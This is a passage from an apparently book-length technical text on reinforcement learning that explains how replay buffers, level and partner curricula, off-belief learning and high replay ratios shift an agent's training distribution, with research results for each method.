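They also proved that hindsight replay is unbiased in deterministic environments where the agent can get from any state to any other. If an action always leads to the same place, it is a way to get there, whatever the agent was aiming for. This helps explain why the method works well for many simulated robots. Adding an unpredictable partner can make the environment non-deterministic, even if the robot's own movements are perfectly reliable.

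Blier and Ollivier derived other methods that stay unbiased when outcomes are random, but whose estimates vary more. In *USHER*, Schramm, Granados and colleagues (2022) kept hindsight replay and corrected its bias with importance weights. They call this survivorship bias because, if a random event can stop a robot from reaching a goal, hindsight replay picks that goal only when the event did not happen.

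Their program takes some goals from what the robot reached and draws a fraction $m$ at random. In simplified notation, the weight for a goal $g$ is

$$W = \frac{f(g \mid s,a)}{m\,f(g \mid s,a) + (1-m)\,f(g \mid s')}.$$

Here $f(g \mid s,a)$ is the probability that hindsight replay will pick $g$ before the action's outcome is known, and $f(g \mid s')$ is the same probability once the next state $s'$ is known. A second network output learns to estimate these probabilities. A record gets less weight if its outcome made the goal more likely to be picked.

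For the courier with $m = 0.5$, successes make up 55% of the samples and get a weight of 0.18, while failures get a weight of 2. The weighted success rate is the correct 10%. To keep the estimates stable, the researchers limited the weights, and a range of about 0.77 to 1.3 worked best. In the courier example, this range would still give an apparent success rate of 42%. The researchers report that the bias became negligible in most of their environments once they allowed weights above 2.

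USHER matched ordinary hindsight replay on deterministic robot-arm tasks. In a driving task, hindsight replay learned to run a red light, while USHER waited. It also had higher success rates in these tests:

| Task | Hindsight replay | USHER |
|---|---|---|
| Throwing a ball that wind may blow off course | 55% | 75% |
| Getting around a blocked path, in simulation | about 50% | near 100% |
| Getting around a blocked path, physical robot | 4 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

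Each method had ten attempts on the physical robot, so the difference there could easily be chance. USHER also needs about 2.5 times as many network evaluations per update, and its proof assumes that the agent can see everything that affects the outcome. A partner's hidden type would violate this assumption. The wind, which stayed the same throughout each attempt, also violated it, but USHER still did better in that test.

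### Unfamiliar records and world models

Some agents learn a world model, a network that predicts what will happen next, and then practise on experience the model generates. If the model predicts an event more or less often than it really happens, the agent practises on data with the same error.

Kauvar, Doyle and colleagues (2023), in *Curious Replay for Model-based Adaptation*, wanted world models to adapt faster when the environment changes. Their priority for a record is

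$$p_i = c\,\beta^{\,v_i} + (L_i + \epsilon)^{a},$$

where $v_i$ is how often the program has already replayed the record and $L_i$ is the world model's error on it. They set $c = 10{,}000$, $\beta = 0.7$, $a = 0.7$ and $\epsilon = 0.01$. The first term falls to about 280 after ten replays and 8 after twenty, so new records get a lot of attention at first. After that, the model's error matters more.

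In one test, a ball appeared in an empty arena after 500,000 steps. Agents with Curious Replay started interacting with it more than six times as fast as agents with uniform replay. In Crafter, a survival game in which tools and resources unlock further achievements, Curious Replay raised the score of the agent DreamerV3 from 14.5 to 19.4, compared with 17.0 for standard prioritised replay. Curious Replay trained more often on moments when the agent held recently discovered resources.

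Only the second term depends on what happened in the record. Suppose people refuse to yield to the delivery robot in 10% of encounters. Refusals are harder to predict, so the program replays them more often. If the priority is the model's error to the power 0.7, and the error is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the outcome, the predicted refusal rate settles near 25%. With a reward of 10 when people yield and −10 when they refuse, the robot then values going ahead at about 5 instead of 8. This calculation ignores the first term and, like the published algorithm, uses no correcting weights.

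Kauvar and colleagues argue that noise is less of a problem for replay than for exploration, because the model only has to fit records already in the buffer. When they replaced the background of a walking task with random images, Curious Replay did as well as uniform replay. But the background did not affect the task, so the test does not show whether the model learns the right frequencies for random events that affect it. With DreamerV3, Curious Replay left the average score on 20 standard control tasks nearly unchanged, though it did worse on some with rare rewards. They also warn that Curious Replay's priorities may not suit tasks that need accurate predictions about a specific part of the world.

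### Sharing surprising records

Agents on a team can also share surprising records with each other. *Selectively Sharing Experiences Improves Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Gerstgrasser, Danino and Keren, 2023) describes SUPER, a method in which each agent sends the records with its largest errors to all its teammates, who add them to their own buffers.

In a pursuit game where several agents have to surround a target, sharing selected records raised the team's reward from 181 to 455. Sharing every record, or the same number chosen at random, brought no significant improvement. Sharing between 1% and 10% of records worked best. The agents must have the same actions and observations, and the environment must respond to them in the same way, or one agent's record would be of little use to another. Even then, the sender's error is only a rough guide to what its teammates can learn from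 a record.

SUPER can change what is in the buffer. Suppose ten agents meet the gift-giving partner and each shares the most surprising tenth of its records. While the agents' estimates are near 1, the records they share are the gifts. For every 100 records of its own, 10 of them gifts, each agent receives 90 more gifts from its teammates, so more than half of the records in its buffer are gifts. The agents keep sharing gifts until their estimates reach about 5, where getting a gift and not getting one are equally surprising.

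The correcting weight with $b = 1$ can't remove the bias introduced by sharing, because it restores the frequencies in the buffer after sharing. To correct the bias, the program would have to mark the shared records and weight them according to how likely an agent was to send them. But if agents share only the most surprising tenth of their records, ordinary outcomes have no chance of being shared, and only each agent's own records show how common they are.

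### Generating new records

In *Prioritized Generative Replay*, Wang, Frans and colleagues (2024) train a diffusion model, the type of network behind many image generators, to produce new records that resemble those in the buffer. They steer it towards records with a high curiosity score, which is the prediction error of a forward model like the one Pathak and colleagues used for exploration. In the standard setting, half of each training batch is real and half is generated.

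In a task where a simulated four-legged robot learns to walk, the average return after 100,000 steps was 928 when generation was steered by curiosity, 727 when it was unsteered, and 497 for REDQ, an algorithm that uses only real records. Steering towards high rewards gave 510, probably because high-reward records contain successful behaviour but not the steps needed to reach it. The researchers also found that steering by curiosity made the training data more varied and reduced overfitting.

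To check the generated records, they carried out each action in the real simulator and compared the results. Records steered by curiosity were about as accurate as unsteered ones. This is a good test when each action has only one outcome. With an unpredictable partner, each generated record could be realistic while surprising responses were far too common overall. Including real records in each batch limits that error. Even these robot tasks needed real records, since both the steered and unsteered versions failed when 87.5% of the records were generated.

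## Replaying chosen environments and past partners

A training program can also store whole environments or partners and return the agent to them. The agent then gathers new experience with its current policy, so none of its data come from an older version of itself.

Suppose the delivery robot often fails at doorways in one crowded building. Replaying a record of a failure shows it the same person refusing to yield. If the program sends the robot back to the building, it meets new people, who yield as often as people there usually do. Choosing the building because of past failures therefore doesn't distort the yield rate within it, but does change how often that kind of building comes up. That change can do lasting harm if the robot can't tell what kind of building it is in when it has to act.

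A stored environment may also fix an outcome that looks random to the agent, such as which of two boxes holds a prize. Replaying that environment then repeats the outcome.

### Prioritised level replay

A level is one version of an environment, such as a particular maze or race track. Jiang's *Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds* (2023) covers prioritised level replay, a method for choosing the level in each episode. The program replays a level from its buffer with probability $p$ and otherwise generates a new one at random. After the episode it scores the level, and the buffer keeps the highest-scoring levels.

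The score usually estimates regret, the best possible return on the level minus the agent's return. If the best possible return in a maze is 10 and the agent gets 4, its regret is 6. A maze with no exit has a regret of 0, because no policy could do better, so there is no reason to replay it.

The program doesn't know the best possible return, so it has to estimate regret without it. Jiang, Dennis and colleagues (2021) tested two estimates in *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design*. One averages the agent's prediction errors over an episode but counts only results that were better than predicted. The other takes the highest return the agent has had on the level and subtracts the return it now predicts. Chance can inflate both estimates. For example, the partner from the previous section gives a gift worth 10 in one encounter out of ten. Once the agent has received the gift, its highest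 past return is 10. Even if it correctly values the encounter at 1, the second method estimates a regret of 9, although the true regret is 0.

The program replays level $i$ with probability

$$P_i = (1-\rho)\,\frac{h(S_i)^{1/\beta}}{\sum_j h(S_j)^{1/\beta}} + \rho\,\frac{c-C_i}{\sum_j (c-C_j)}.$$

Here $S_i$ is the level's score, $h$ turns scores into priorities, $c$ is the current episode's number and $C_i$ is the episode in which the program last scored the level. The last term brings back levels whose scores may be out of date. Jiang's grid-world experiments used priorities based on rank, with $\beta = 0.1$ and $\rho = 0.3$. If the priority is 1 divided by the rank, the second-ranked level gets about a thousandth of the first's weight, so nearly all other levels come back only because their scores are old.

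In the original method the agent trained on new levels as well as replayed ones. The 2021 paper showed that this weakens the method's guarantee. Suppose training reaches an equilibrium, where neither the agent nor the program choosing the levels can do better by changing alone. If returns lie between $B^-$ and $B^+$, the agent's largest regret on any level is then within

$$2\,(B^+ - B^-)(1-p)$$

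of the smallest achievable. With returns between 0 and 1 and $p = 0.5$, this is 1, which guarantees nothing. If the program only scores new levels and trains the agent solely on replayed ones, the gap disappears. The agent then learns from less data, but in the researchers' maze and racing tests it did better on unfamiliar levels.

### Fruit Choice

Jiang and colleagues used this stricter version in their 2022 paper on hidden factors. In one task, the agent crosses up to eight rooms, kicking open locked doors on the way, and eats either an apple or a banana in the last room. Each level has one correct fruit, and the agent can't see which. The reward is 3 for a correct apple, 10 for a correct banana, and 0 for the wrong fruit. The apple is correct in 70% of deployment levels, so always eating the apple earns an average of 0.7 × 3 = 2.1, and always eating the banana earns an average of 0.3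 × 10 = 3.0.

Level replay keeps changing which fruit is better in training. An agent that always eats the banana has a regret of 3 on apple levels and 0 on banana levels, so the program replays apple levels. Once these make up more than 10/13 (77%) of training, the apple is the better choice and the agent switches to it. Its regret is then 10 on banana levels and 0 on apple levels, so the program replays banana levels again.

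In principle this could stabilize, because an agent that eats the apple 23% of the time has the same regret, about 2.3, on both kinds of level. That agent would earn 2.8 in deployment, slightly less than the best possible 3.0. In the experiment, however, the share of apple levels kept swinging widely. After 200 million steps, agents with level replay had the lowest returns. The returns of agents trained on random levels plateaued at about 1.0 because those agents had trouble getting through the rooms.

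Training worked when the program chose the rooms but the correct fruit was drawn at the deployment rate of 70%. These agents solved more complex layouts, and when they solved a level, they had learned to choose the banana. Level replay also did less harm when the researchers lowered the deployment rate to 50% or 30%. Making the apple the better choice takes only a small shift from 70%, but a large one from 30%.

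### Black ice

The other task put black ice on race tracks. The ice is invisible, and the car can't accelerate or brake on icy tiles. In deployment, about 6% of tiles are icy on average, though the rate varies by track. The researchers trained ten agents with each method and tested them on Formula 1 tracks, which were longer and more complex than the training tracks.

| Ice on the test tracks | Random levels | Level replay | Level replay, ice at deployment rates | SAMPLR |
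|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deployment mix | 581 | 543 | 618 | 616 |
| 20% of tiles | 332 | 323 | 363 | 393 |
| 40% of tiles | 95 | 43 | 75 | 195 |
| 60% of tiles | −76 | −115 | −79 | −1 |
| 80% of tiles | −131 | −151 | −139 | −111 |

On the deployment mix, level replay did clearly worse than SAMPLR, the correction for hidden factors mentioned earlier. The gap was 73 points, more than three times its standard error. The evidence that level replay did worse than random levels is much weaker, because that gap was only 1.2 times its standard error.

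Level replay showed the agent less ice than random sampling did. The earlier example of a car that learns to drive too slowly was based on the opposite expectation, that level replay would favor ice because ice is difficult. Jiang and colleagues suggest this is because returns are higher on dry tracks, and regret grows with returns. For example, a car that gets 80% of the best possible return has a regret of 160 on a dry track where the best is 800, but only 20 on an icy track where the best is 100. The agent was therefore more likely to be overconfident than overcautious, and it did worst on every icy test track. Designers have to measure which way a curriculum shifts the data.

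### Fictitious transitions

SAMPLR corrects each update while the car drives on the chosen track. A single step works like this:

1. The program copies the car's exact physical state into a second simulator.
2. It estimates the track's ice rate from the deployment distribution and from the tiles the car has already crossed.
3. In the second simulator, it redraws the ice on all the tiles ahead at that rate.
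4. The agent chooses an action.
5. The second simulator carries out the action, which gives a reward $r'_t$ and a next state $s'_{t+1}$. Jiang and colleagues call this a fictitious transition.
6. The program updates the agent using the error $r'_t + \gamma V(s'_{t+1}) - V(s'_t)$, where $V$ is the estimated value of a state.
7. The original simulator carries out the same action on the chosen track, and the car drives on from there.

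If the car has crossed $N_+$ icy and $N_-$ dry tiles, the expected ice rate ahead is

$$\frac{1+N_+}{16+N_+ + N_-}.$$

The estimated chance that the next tile is icy starts at 6%. If the car crosses six icy tiles and four dry ones on a track where 60% of tiles are icy, the estimate rises to 27%. The car gets plenty of practice recovering from skids, but in its updates the next tile is icy 27% of the time, as a driver who knew the deployment distribution would expect after those ten tiles. The chosen track therefore determines how often each situation occurs, and the second simulator corrects what happens next in the updates.

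SAMPLR did no better on the deployment mix than drawing the ice at deployment rates. It did better on icier tracks, such as those with 40% ice, where it scored 195 and the simpler method scored 75. The second simulator is therefore mainly worth using when rare conditions matter.

SAMPLR requires a simulator that can be reset to any given state and a designer who knows the deployment distribution of the hidden factor or can estimate it from samples. The racing experiment met both requirements perfectly, so it doesn't show how well SAMPLR works with a learned simulator or a poor estimate. Both requirements are hard to meet with human partners, because nobody can reset a person to an earlier moment and designers often don't know how common each kind of partner will be.

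### Past opponents

Programs that store partners build on fictitious play, an idea from 1951 in which a player repeatedly chooses the best response to the average of its opponent's past behaviour. The self-play version keeps frozen copies of the agent's earlier policies and uses them as opponents. This helps keep the agent from cycling through the same strategies. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, an agent that trains only against its latest version learns paper to beat rock, then scissors to beat paper, and then rock again.

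Hernandez (2022), in *Opponent Awareness at all levels of the Multiagent Reinforcement Learning Stack*, proved that drawing opponents uniformly from a growing collection favours the earlier ones because they have been available for longer. If the program adds one copy of the agent before each round and then picks an opponent uniformly at random, over 100 rounds the ten oldest copies supply 33% of the opponents and the fifty newest supply 16%. The oldest copies are usually also the weakest, so the agent often practises against beginners' mistakes.

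AlphaStar, the DeepMind program that reached grandmaster level in *StarCraft II* in 2019, trained more often against stored opponents it tended to lose to. Suppose an agent wins 90%, 50% and 10% of its games against three stored opponents, and the program weights each opponent by the square of the agent's loss rate. The agent then plays 1%, 23% and 76% of its games against them. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, this bias can be useful, because a strategy that no opponent can exploit is safe against any mix of opponents. Such a strategy may still win less often against ordinary players than one designed to exploit their mistakes.

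Favouring difficult partners has a clearer drawback in cooperative tasks. *Beyond Partner Diversity* (2026) describes it as moving training away from average performance and towards the worst case. Its experiments sampled partners uniformly so that partner weighting would not affect the comparison between methods. In *A Minimax Approach to Ad Hoc Teamwork*, Villin, Kleine Buening and Dimitrakakis (2025) deliberately train against the worst-case mix of partners, because designers may not know which mix an agent will meet in deployment. In their tests, which included cooking tasks, this was more robust than self-play or fictitious play.

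Such caution can reduce average reward, as in the trust example. Trusting a reliable partner gives a reward of 2, and trusting an exploitative one gives −4. An agent that minimizes its maximum regret trusts one time in three, which gives a regret of 4/3 with either type. If 90% of partners in deployment are reliable, this agent averages 0.47 per encounter, compared with 1.4 if it always trusted.

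### Partners at several skill levels

In *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021) used stored partners to train an agent to cooperate with people. Their method, Fictitious Co-Play, first trains 32 agents separately by self-play in a version of the cooking game *Overcooked*. The agents differ only in their random starting weights, but this can lead them to different habits, such as walking clockwise or anticlockwise round a kitchen. The method keeps three copies of each agent: one untrained, one that earns about half of its final reward, and one fully trained. It then freezes all 96 copies and trains a new agent with partners drawn uniformly from them.

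A third of the new agent's partners are therefore untrained and another third only half-trained. Few real teams would have such a mix, but leaving out the weaker partners made the agent much worse. The table shows the average number of soups delivered per game. The "imitation of people" is a network trained to copy recorded human play.

| Test partner | Trained with all three skill levels | Trained with expert partners only |
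|---|---|---|
| Imitation of people | 10.6 | 4.7 |
| Self-play agents of mixed skill | 11.2 | 6.9 |
| Untrained agents | 8.6 | 1.0 |

The larger number of partners doesn't explain this. Fictitious Co-Play trained with only twelve partners, drawn from four original agents, still made 8.4 deliveries with the model that imitates people, compared with 4.7 for an agent trained with 32 experts.

The researchers then paired their agents with 114 people recruited online, who each played 20 one-minute games. Teams with the Fictitious Co-Play agent delivered significantly more soup than teams with agents trained by self-play, jointly in a population of 32, or with a model that imitates people ($p < 0.001$). Removing the weaker partners from training again made the agent significantly worse. Participants also preferred the Fictitious Co-Play agent to the others, though the preference over the agent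 trained with the model of people was barely significant ($p = 0.047$).

People spent much of the game standing still. An agent trained only with experts rarely meets a partner who stands still, but the Fictitious Co-Play agent was used to this from training with untrained and half-trained partners. It was able to move on 35% of its steps, more than any other agent, which suggests that it got stuck behind its partner less often. It also used the two cooking pots about equally, choosing its favourite 55.5% of the time. People chose theirs about 57% of the time, while the other agents strongly preferred one pot.

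Training with too many weak partners probably did little harm, because the agent has a memory and can usually tell a novice from an expert after a few seconds of play. The participants were also new to this version of the game, which suited an agent trained with so many beginners. Tests with imitations of people also need some caution, because *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) compared such imitations with recorded human games and found that they did not cover everything people do.

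### Off-belief learning

Agents that train together can also come to depend on private codes. Researchers often study this in Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see their partner's cards but not their own and can give each other only a limited number of hints. *Off-Belief Learning* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2021) reports that agents trained with one self-play method, the Simplified Action Decoder, averaged 23.97 points out of 25 when paired with themselves and 2.52 when paired with agents from other training runs of the same method. The frozen pricing programs had a similar problem when they faced rivals from other runs.

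A smaller game shows how this happens. Alice sees whether a pet is a cat or a dog, and Bob has to guess which it is. A right guess earns the team 10 points and a wrong one loses 10. Alice can switch on a light without a penalty, give up 5 points to let Bob see the pet, or end the game for 1 point. Bob can decline to guess, which earns 0.5. Self-play agents use the light as a code and earn 10. But in some runs "on" means cat and in others it means dog, so if both codes are equally common, agents from different runs average 0 together.

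Off-belief learning prevents such codes by having the agent interpret past actions as if a fixed policy $\pi_0$, usually one that acts at random, had chosen them, while assuming that future actions will come from the policy being trained, $\pi_1$. If Alice switches on the light, Bob treats that as a random act that gives no information about the pet. A guess is then worth 0 on average, so he takes the 0.5. Alice does better by showing him the pet, which reduces the team's reward by 5 but lets Bob guess correctly for 10. The team then earns 10 − 5 = 5 with a partner from any run.

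In Hanabi, the researchers first train a belief model on games played by $\pi_0$ to predict a player's hidden cards from what the player has observed. While $\pi_1$ is learning, the program samples a possible hand from this model at each turn, simulates the player's action and the partner's reply, and uses the result for the update. SAMPLR's fictitious transitions are adapted from this procedure, but they are meant to restore the true frequencies, whereas off-belief learning deliberately makes the false assumption that the partner has played at random.

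That assumption lowers scores somewhat, because sensible hints carry extra information. Repeating the process recovers most of the lost points. At level 2, agents interpret past actions as if the level 1 policy had chosen them, and each later level builds on the one before it in the same way. In the table, Other-Play is an earlier method that stops agents from basing codes on interchangeable features, such as the colours of the cards. The human imitator is a network trained on games from an online platform.

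| Training method | With itself | With other runs | With a human imitator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simplified Action Decoder | 23.97 | 2.52 | 0.83 |
| Other-Play | 24.14 | 21.77 | 8.55 |
| Off-belief learning, level 1 | 20.92 | 20.85 | 13.56 |
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 24.10 | 23.76 | 16.76 |

The agents in the first row had a different network design, so their scores are not strictly comparable with the others. But the Other-Play and off-belief learning agents had the same design, and off-belief learning nearly doubled Other-Play's score with the human imitator.

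### A belief model outside its own games

Off-belief learning has its own training-distribution mismatch. The first belief model learns from random play, which scores close to 0. The program then uses that model in the games of $\pi_1$, which scores about 20 points and reaches situations that random players almost never see. In *Off-Team Learning*, Cui, Hu and colleagues (2022) tested the model on a harder version of Hanabi that allows fewer mistakes, and they removed the check that normally rejects impossible hands. The share of turns on which the model produced a hand consistent with what the players knew fell to about 83%.

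Training the belief model directly on $\pi_1$'s games would teach it what $\pi_1$'s actions reveal, and the private codes could return. Cui and colleagues therefore use $\pi_1$'s games only to supply the situations. In each one, the program samples a hand from the current belief model, lets $\pi_0$ take the next action and trains the model on the result. The share of sampled hands that were possible stayed above 99.5%, and the level 1 score with agents from other runs rose from 16.71 to 21.15.

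These conditions were deliberately severe. With the check for impossible hands restored, the score rose only from 20.17 to 21.05. The researchers also describe their methods as rough approximations of the exact solution.

They applied the same idea to unfamiliar partners by adding 3,200 recorded games of a particular partner to the agent's training. The average score with the human imitator rose from 16.19 to 16.64. The agent also caused 29% fewer failures in which the team plays too many wrong cards and loses all its points.

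### Recent partner curricula

Fictitious Co-Play fixes its partners in advance, regardless of what the agent later finds difficult. *ROTATE* (Wang, Nativi and colleagues, 2025) generates new partners during training. It alternates between training a partner with which the agent has high regret and training the agent with all the partners so far. Regret here is the return the partner could achieve with its ideal teammate minus the return it achieves with the agent.

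The simplest way for a partner to raise this regret is to cooperate perfectly with its ideal teammate and sabotage the task when it notices it is playing with anyone else. The agent learns little from such partners and is unlikely to meet them in deployment. Wang and colleagues showed this in a five-round game where two players earn 1 point for matching choices and either can end the game, which loses the team 1 point. When the program maximised regret over whole games, the last partner it generated was almost certain to end the game in more than a third of the possible situations.

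ROTATE measures regret from every situation that comes up in training, and it also rewards the partner for how well some teammate could still do from there. Ruining the task lowers that reward, so the partner gains nothing from sabotage. In the five-round game, its partners almost never ended the game early. Against 9 to 13 unfamiliar partners per task, ROTATE had the highest average return in five of six tasks. A moderate reward for competence worked better than a high one, and the most cooperative partners were not the best for training.

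ROTATE samples its stored partners uniformly. Favouring the hardest ones could keep the agent training with partners it can never fully satisfy. For example, if two players must simultaneously pick different objects, no single choice suits both a partner who always takes the first object and one who always takes the second. But because the collection keeps growing, under uniform sampling the agent again meets the earliest partners most often over the course of training.

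The choice of test partners also affects which method looks best. Fictitious Co-Play did especially well with test partners that resembled its training partners. *JaxAHT* (2026), a software library for comparing such methods, includes both Fictitious Co-Play and ROTATE.

*Benchmarking the Limits of In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (2026) notes that agents trained with a population of partners often adapt little to behaviour outside it. People also change their behaviour in response to the agent, which most stored partners don't do. Biswas, Kalwar and colleagues (2026), in *NestRL*, therefore train partners that adapt. They train a set of partners to adjust to simple hand-written policies, freeze what the partners have learned and then train the final agent with them. The partners can still respond to the agent during a game, but they can't develop a private code with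 it because their training is over.

In a version of *Overcooked* where a team has to agree on one of three recipes without talking, NestRL agents did better than earlier methods when paired with unfamiliar adaptive agents and with 25 human participants. The method assumes that people adapt by anticipating what their teammate will do, and Biswas and colleagues acknowledge that people sometimes adapt in other ways.

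## Sample efficiency: learning more from fewer encounters

Sample efficiency is how little new experience an agent needs to reach a given performance. Designers value it because human partners' time is expensive and a real robot can't practise faster than real time. But learning quickly changes the training distribution. An agent that finishes early has had fewer separate encounters and has usually trained on each one more often. It also stops making mistakes sooner, including some that would have shown it how partners react.

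### Behaviour the agent never meets

Suppose a partner behaves badly in a fraction $q$ of encounters, at random. The chance that an agent never sees this in $n$ encounters is

$$(1-q)^n.$$

For behaviour that occurs once in 1,000 encounters, this gives:

| Encounters in training | Chance of never seeing the behaviour |
|---|---|
| 500 | 61% |
| 1,000 | 37% |
| 3,000 | 5% |
| 10,000 | 0.005% (about 1 in 22,000) |

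Reusing experience does not change these figures. An agent that trains on each of 500 encounters 20 times makes 10,000 updates, but the chance that it missed the behaviour is still 61%. If it did miss the behaviour, it has no record of it to replay or reweight.

An agent cannot judge how common a behaviour is from meeting it once. Suppose a normal encounter with a partner is worth 1, a bad one is worth −2,000, and about 1 in 1,000 is bad. The average is then about −1, so the agent should avoid this partner. After 500 encounters, 61% of agents have seen nothing bad and value the partner at 1. Another 30% have seen exactly one bad encounter and value the partner at about −3. No agent's estimate is close to −1, although the average estimate over many agents is correct.

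People react in some ways only after the agent has made a mistake. Suppose that when the delivery robot cuts in front of people, one person in 20 stops dead and blocks the corridor. A slow learner that cuts in 100 times before learning to wait has a 0.6% chance of never seeing this reaction. For a fast learner that cuts in only 10 times, the chance is 60%. Missing this reaction does no harm if the trained robot never cuts in, but it matters if a sensor fault makes the robot do so by accident.

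### The replay ratio and the primacy bias

The replay ratio is the number of training updates per new step of experience. The 2015 version of DQN made one update every four steps, a ratio of 0.25. According to *R2R2* (2026), standard off-policy methods usually keep the ratio at 1 or below to avoid overfitting, while recent ones tend to use ratios of around 20.

Reuse is uneven if the buffer keeps everything. At step $n$, a program with replay ratio $\rho$ and batches of $B$ records makes $\rho B$ draws from $n$ records. By step $T$, it has therefore drawn the record from step $t$ about

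$$\rho B \ln\frac{T}{t}$$

times. In a million steps with $\rho = 1$ and $B = 32$, it draws the record from step 1,000 about 221 times and the record from step 500,000 about 22 times. Raising the replay ratio multiplies both numbers.

In *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022) found that heavy training on early experience can do lasting damage to an agent. They define the primacy bias as a tendency to overfit early experiences at the expense of later learning. In an extreme case, they let a soft actor-critic agent controlling a simulated four-legged robot collect 100 steps of experience, then updated it 100,000 times on those steps. They then resumed normal training, with one update per step, but the agent had not recovered after almost a million new steps.

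A second experiment tested whether such agents fail because they collect poor data. An agent trained with nine updates per step performed badly, but a new agent with random weights quickly learned to perform well from the first agent's replay buffer. The data had been good enough, but the first agent's network could no longer learn from them.

Their remedy is to reset some or all of the network to random weights at regular intervals while keeping the replay buffer. Performance drops after each reset but typically recovers within a few thousand steps, because the new weights can learn from everything collected so far. Emptying the buffer as well made performance much worse.

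The table gives the average of the middle half of scores, using each method's best settings. Atari scores are scaled so that random play is 0 and human play is 1, and robot scores are out of 1,000.

| Task | Without resets | With resets |
|---|---|---|
| 26 Atari games | 0.38 | 0.48 |
| Simulated robots, exact measurements as input | 501 | 656 |
| Simulated robots, camera images as input | 569 | 762 |

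The confidence intervals in the second row overlap, so that gain is less certain than the others. Resets helped more at higher replay ratios, and with exact measurements they more than doubled the score at a ratio of 32. They brought no major benefit on some tasks, such as making a simulated cheetah run.

A reset removes the effect of having trained on some records first, but it does not correct the mixture of records in the buffer. If the delivery robot met mostly hurried people early on, its reset network trains on the records of those same people again.

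### Later work on high replay ratios

Hussing and Voelcker (2024), in *Dissecting Deep RL with High Update Ratios*, link much of the damage from high replay ratios to value divergence, in which the network's estimates grow far beyond any return the agent could earn. The network overestimates the value of actions the agent has not tried, and those estimates feed into later targets. Normalising part of the network let their agents learn at high ratios without resets. Overfitting to early data may therefore not be the main reason high replay ratios fail.

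*Rank Collapse Is Recoverable, Growing |Q| Is Not* (Bu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) distinguished growing value estimates from the loss of active units in the network. In its 612 training runs, a guard program stopped any run whose values or errors exploded. In one task at a replay ratio of 16, more than three quarters of the network's units became dormant, yet the agents kept improving and the guard stopped none of the runs. In another task at a ratio of only 4, the guard stopped 31 of 64 runs, although the runs differed only in their random seeds. How fast the values grew early in training helped predict which runs the guard would stop soonest, while the share of dormant units was no better than chance at predicting this.

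These networks were unusually large and deliberately lacked normalisation. Adding it reduced the number of stopped runs from 17 of 32 to none, but also lowered the typical final return. Normalisation does not always replace resets. *FIRE* (2026) reports that SimBa, a normalised network design, had not benefited from replay ratios above 1 without resets. The paper's gentler reinitialisation method did as well as full resets or better.

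The best ratio also depends on the task. In *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026), more reuse consistently helped in the Atari game *BankHeist*, where rewards are sparse, but performance in *Breakout* peaked at a low ratio.

### Learning from another agent's experience

If experience is hard to collect, an obvious approach is to let one agent learn from another's. Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021) tested this with pairs of agents in *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. The active agent played Atari games and filled a replay buffer. The passive agent had the same network design but different starting weights, and it trained on the same batches in the same order without controlling the game.

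The passive agent generally did far worse, a gap the researchers call the tandem effect. After 100 million steps, the two agents preferred different actions in more than 75% of states on average across 57 games. In about 12 games, the passive agent strongly overestimated some values, and the errors grew as training went on. The researchers tested three possible causes of the tandem effect.

The first possible explanation was that the passive agent's targets include its own faulty estimates. Training both networks on the active agent's targets stopped the overestimation but closed only a little of the performance gap between the agents. In all but the easiest games, the passive agent still failed to learn effectively.

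The second was missing data. If an agent has 18 actions and explores at a rate of 0.01, it takes each non-preferred action about once in 1,800 visits to a state. Passive agents did better relative to their active partners when those partners explored more. A larger buffer mostly delayed the failure. Training the passive agent more often on the same data made it worse, so the problem was not too few updates.

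The third factor was function approximation. A network estimates the values of rarely tried actions by generalizing from common ones, and these estimates can be wrong. On small control tasks, the performance gap between the active and passive agents was smaller with wider networks and larger with deeper ones. When the two Atari agents shared every layer except the last, and the passive agent trained its own last layer, it performed as well as the active agent.

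The researchers conclude that the tandem effect comes mainly from the second and third causes together. The passive agent cannot try the rare actions it overrates, so it lacks the corrective feedback that Kumar and colleagues described.

In a harsher test, the researchers copied a well-trained agent, froze the original and trained the copy on the original's play. Although the two agents started out identical, the copy's performance soon collapsed in all but the easiest games. This happened even when the copy only had to predict the returns of the frozen policy. Its predictions were accurate for the actions in the data, but it then chose actions that the data seldom included.

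When 10% to 20% of the passive agent's training data came from its own play, the gap shrank substantially, and at 50% it disappeared. The hunters in Böhmer and colleagues' experiment likewise controlled half of their own training episodes. The passive agent's improvement also suggests that an agent trained only on recordings of how someone else handled a partner may misjudge the actions that person avoided.

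### Policy churn

An agent that collects its own data also explores in an unplanned way, because training updates change which actions it prefers. *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn* (Schaul, Barreto and colleagues, 2022) measured how often a single update changes the agent's highest-rated action. In Atari games, it changed in about 9% of states for Double DQN, a version of DQN, and about 6% for R2D2, a larger agent with memory. The researchers had asked more than 50 practitioners how many updates it would take to change the preferred action in 10% of states. The median guess was 1,000, but the measured number was about one.

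Most of these changes do not improve the policy. In *Pong*, the preferred action still changed in about 5% of states per update after performance had levelled off. Such changes can be harmless because several actions may be equally good, for example when the ball is far away.

The changes help the agent explore. Double DQN normally kept $\varepsilon$ at 0.01 after an initial phase, but setting it to 0 instead still gave good results in many games. In another version, the agent chose its actions with an old copy of its network, refreshed only every 120,000 frames, which removed most of the churn from its behaviour. Performance then sometimes fell even with $\varepsilon$ at 0.01, and often collapsed with $\varepsilon$ at 0.

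The most likely cause of churn is noisy updates to a network in which changing one estimate shifts many others. Churn fell dramatically when the researchers trained only a linear function. *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect* (2024) describes how churn can also do harm, because changes in the values and the policy feed each other and bias later updates.

Even with $\varepsilon$ set to 0, the behaviour policy therefore differs from the final policy, because partners face a changing policy during training and a frozen version in deployment. Schaul and colleagues also expect churn to explore unevenly, favouring actions the agent already rates almost as highly as the best one. If so, churn would reveal how partners respond to slightly different play, but seldom how they respond to a serious mistake.

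### The indoor-training effect

When experience is limited, an agent can do better if it trains under easier conditions than it will face, although the differences between training and deployment discussed so far have mostly seemed harmful. *The Indoor-Training Effect* (Bono, Madan and colleagues, 2024) compares this to learning tennis indoors, without wind, before playing outside.

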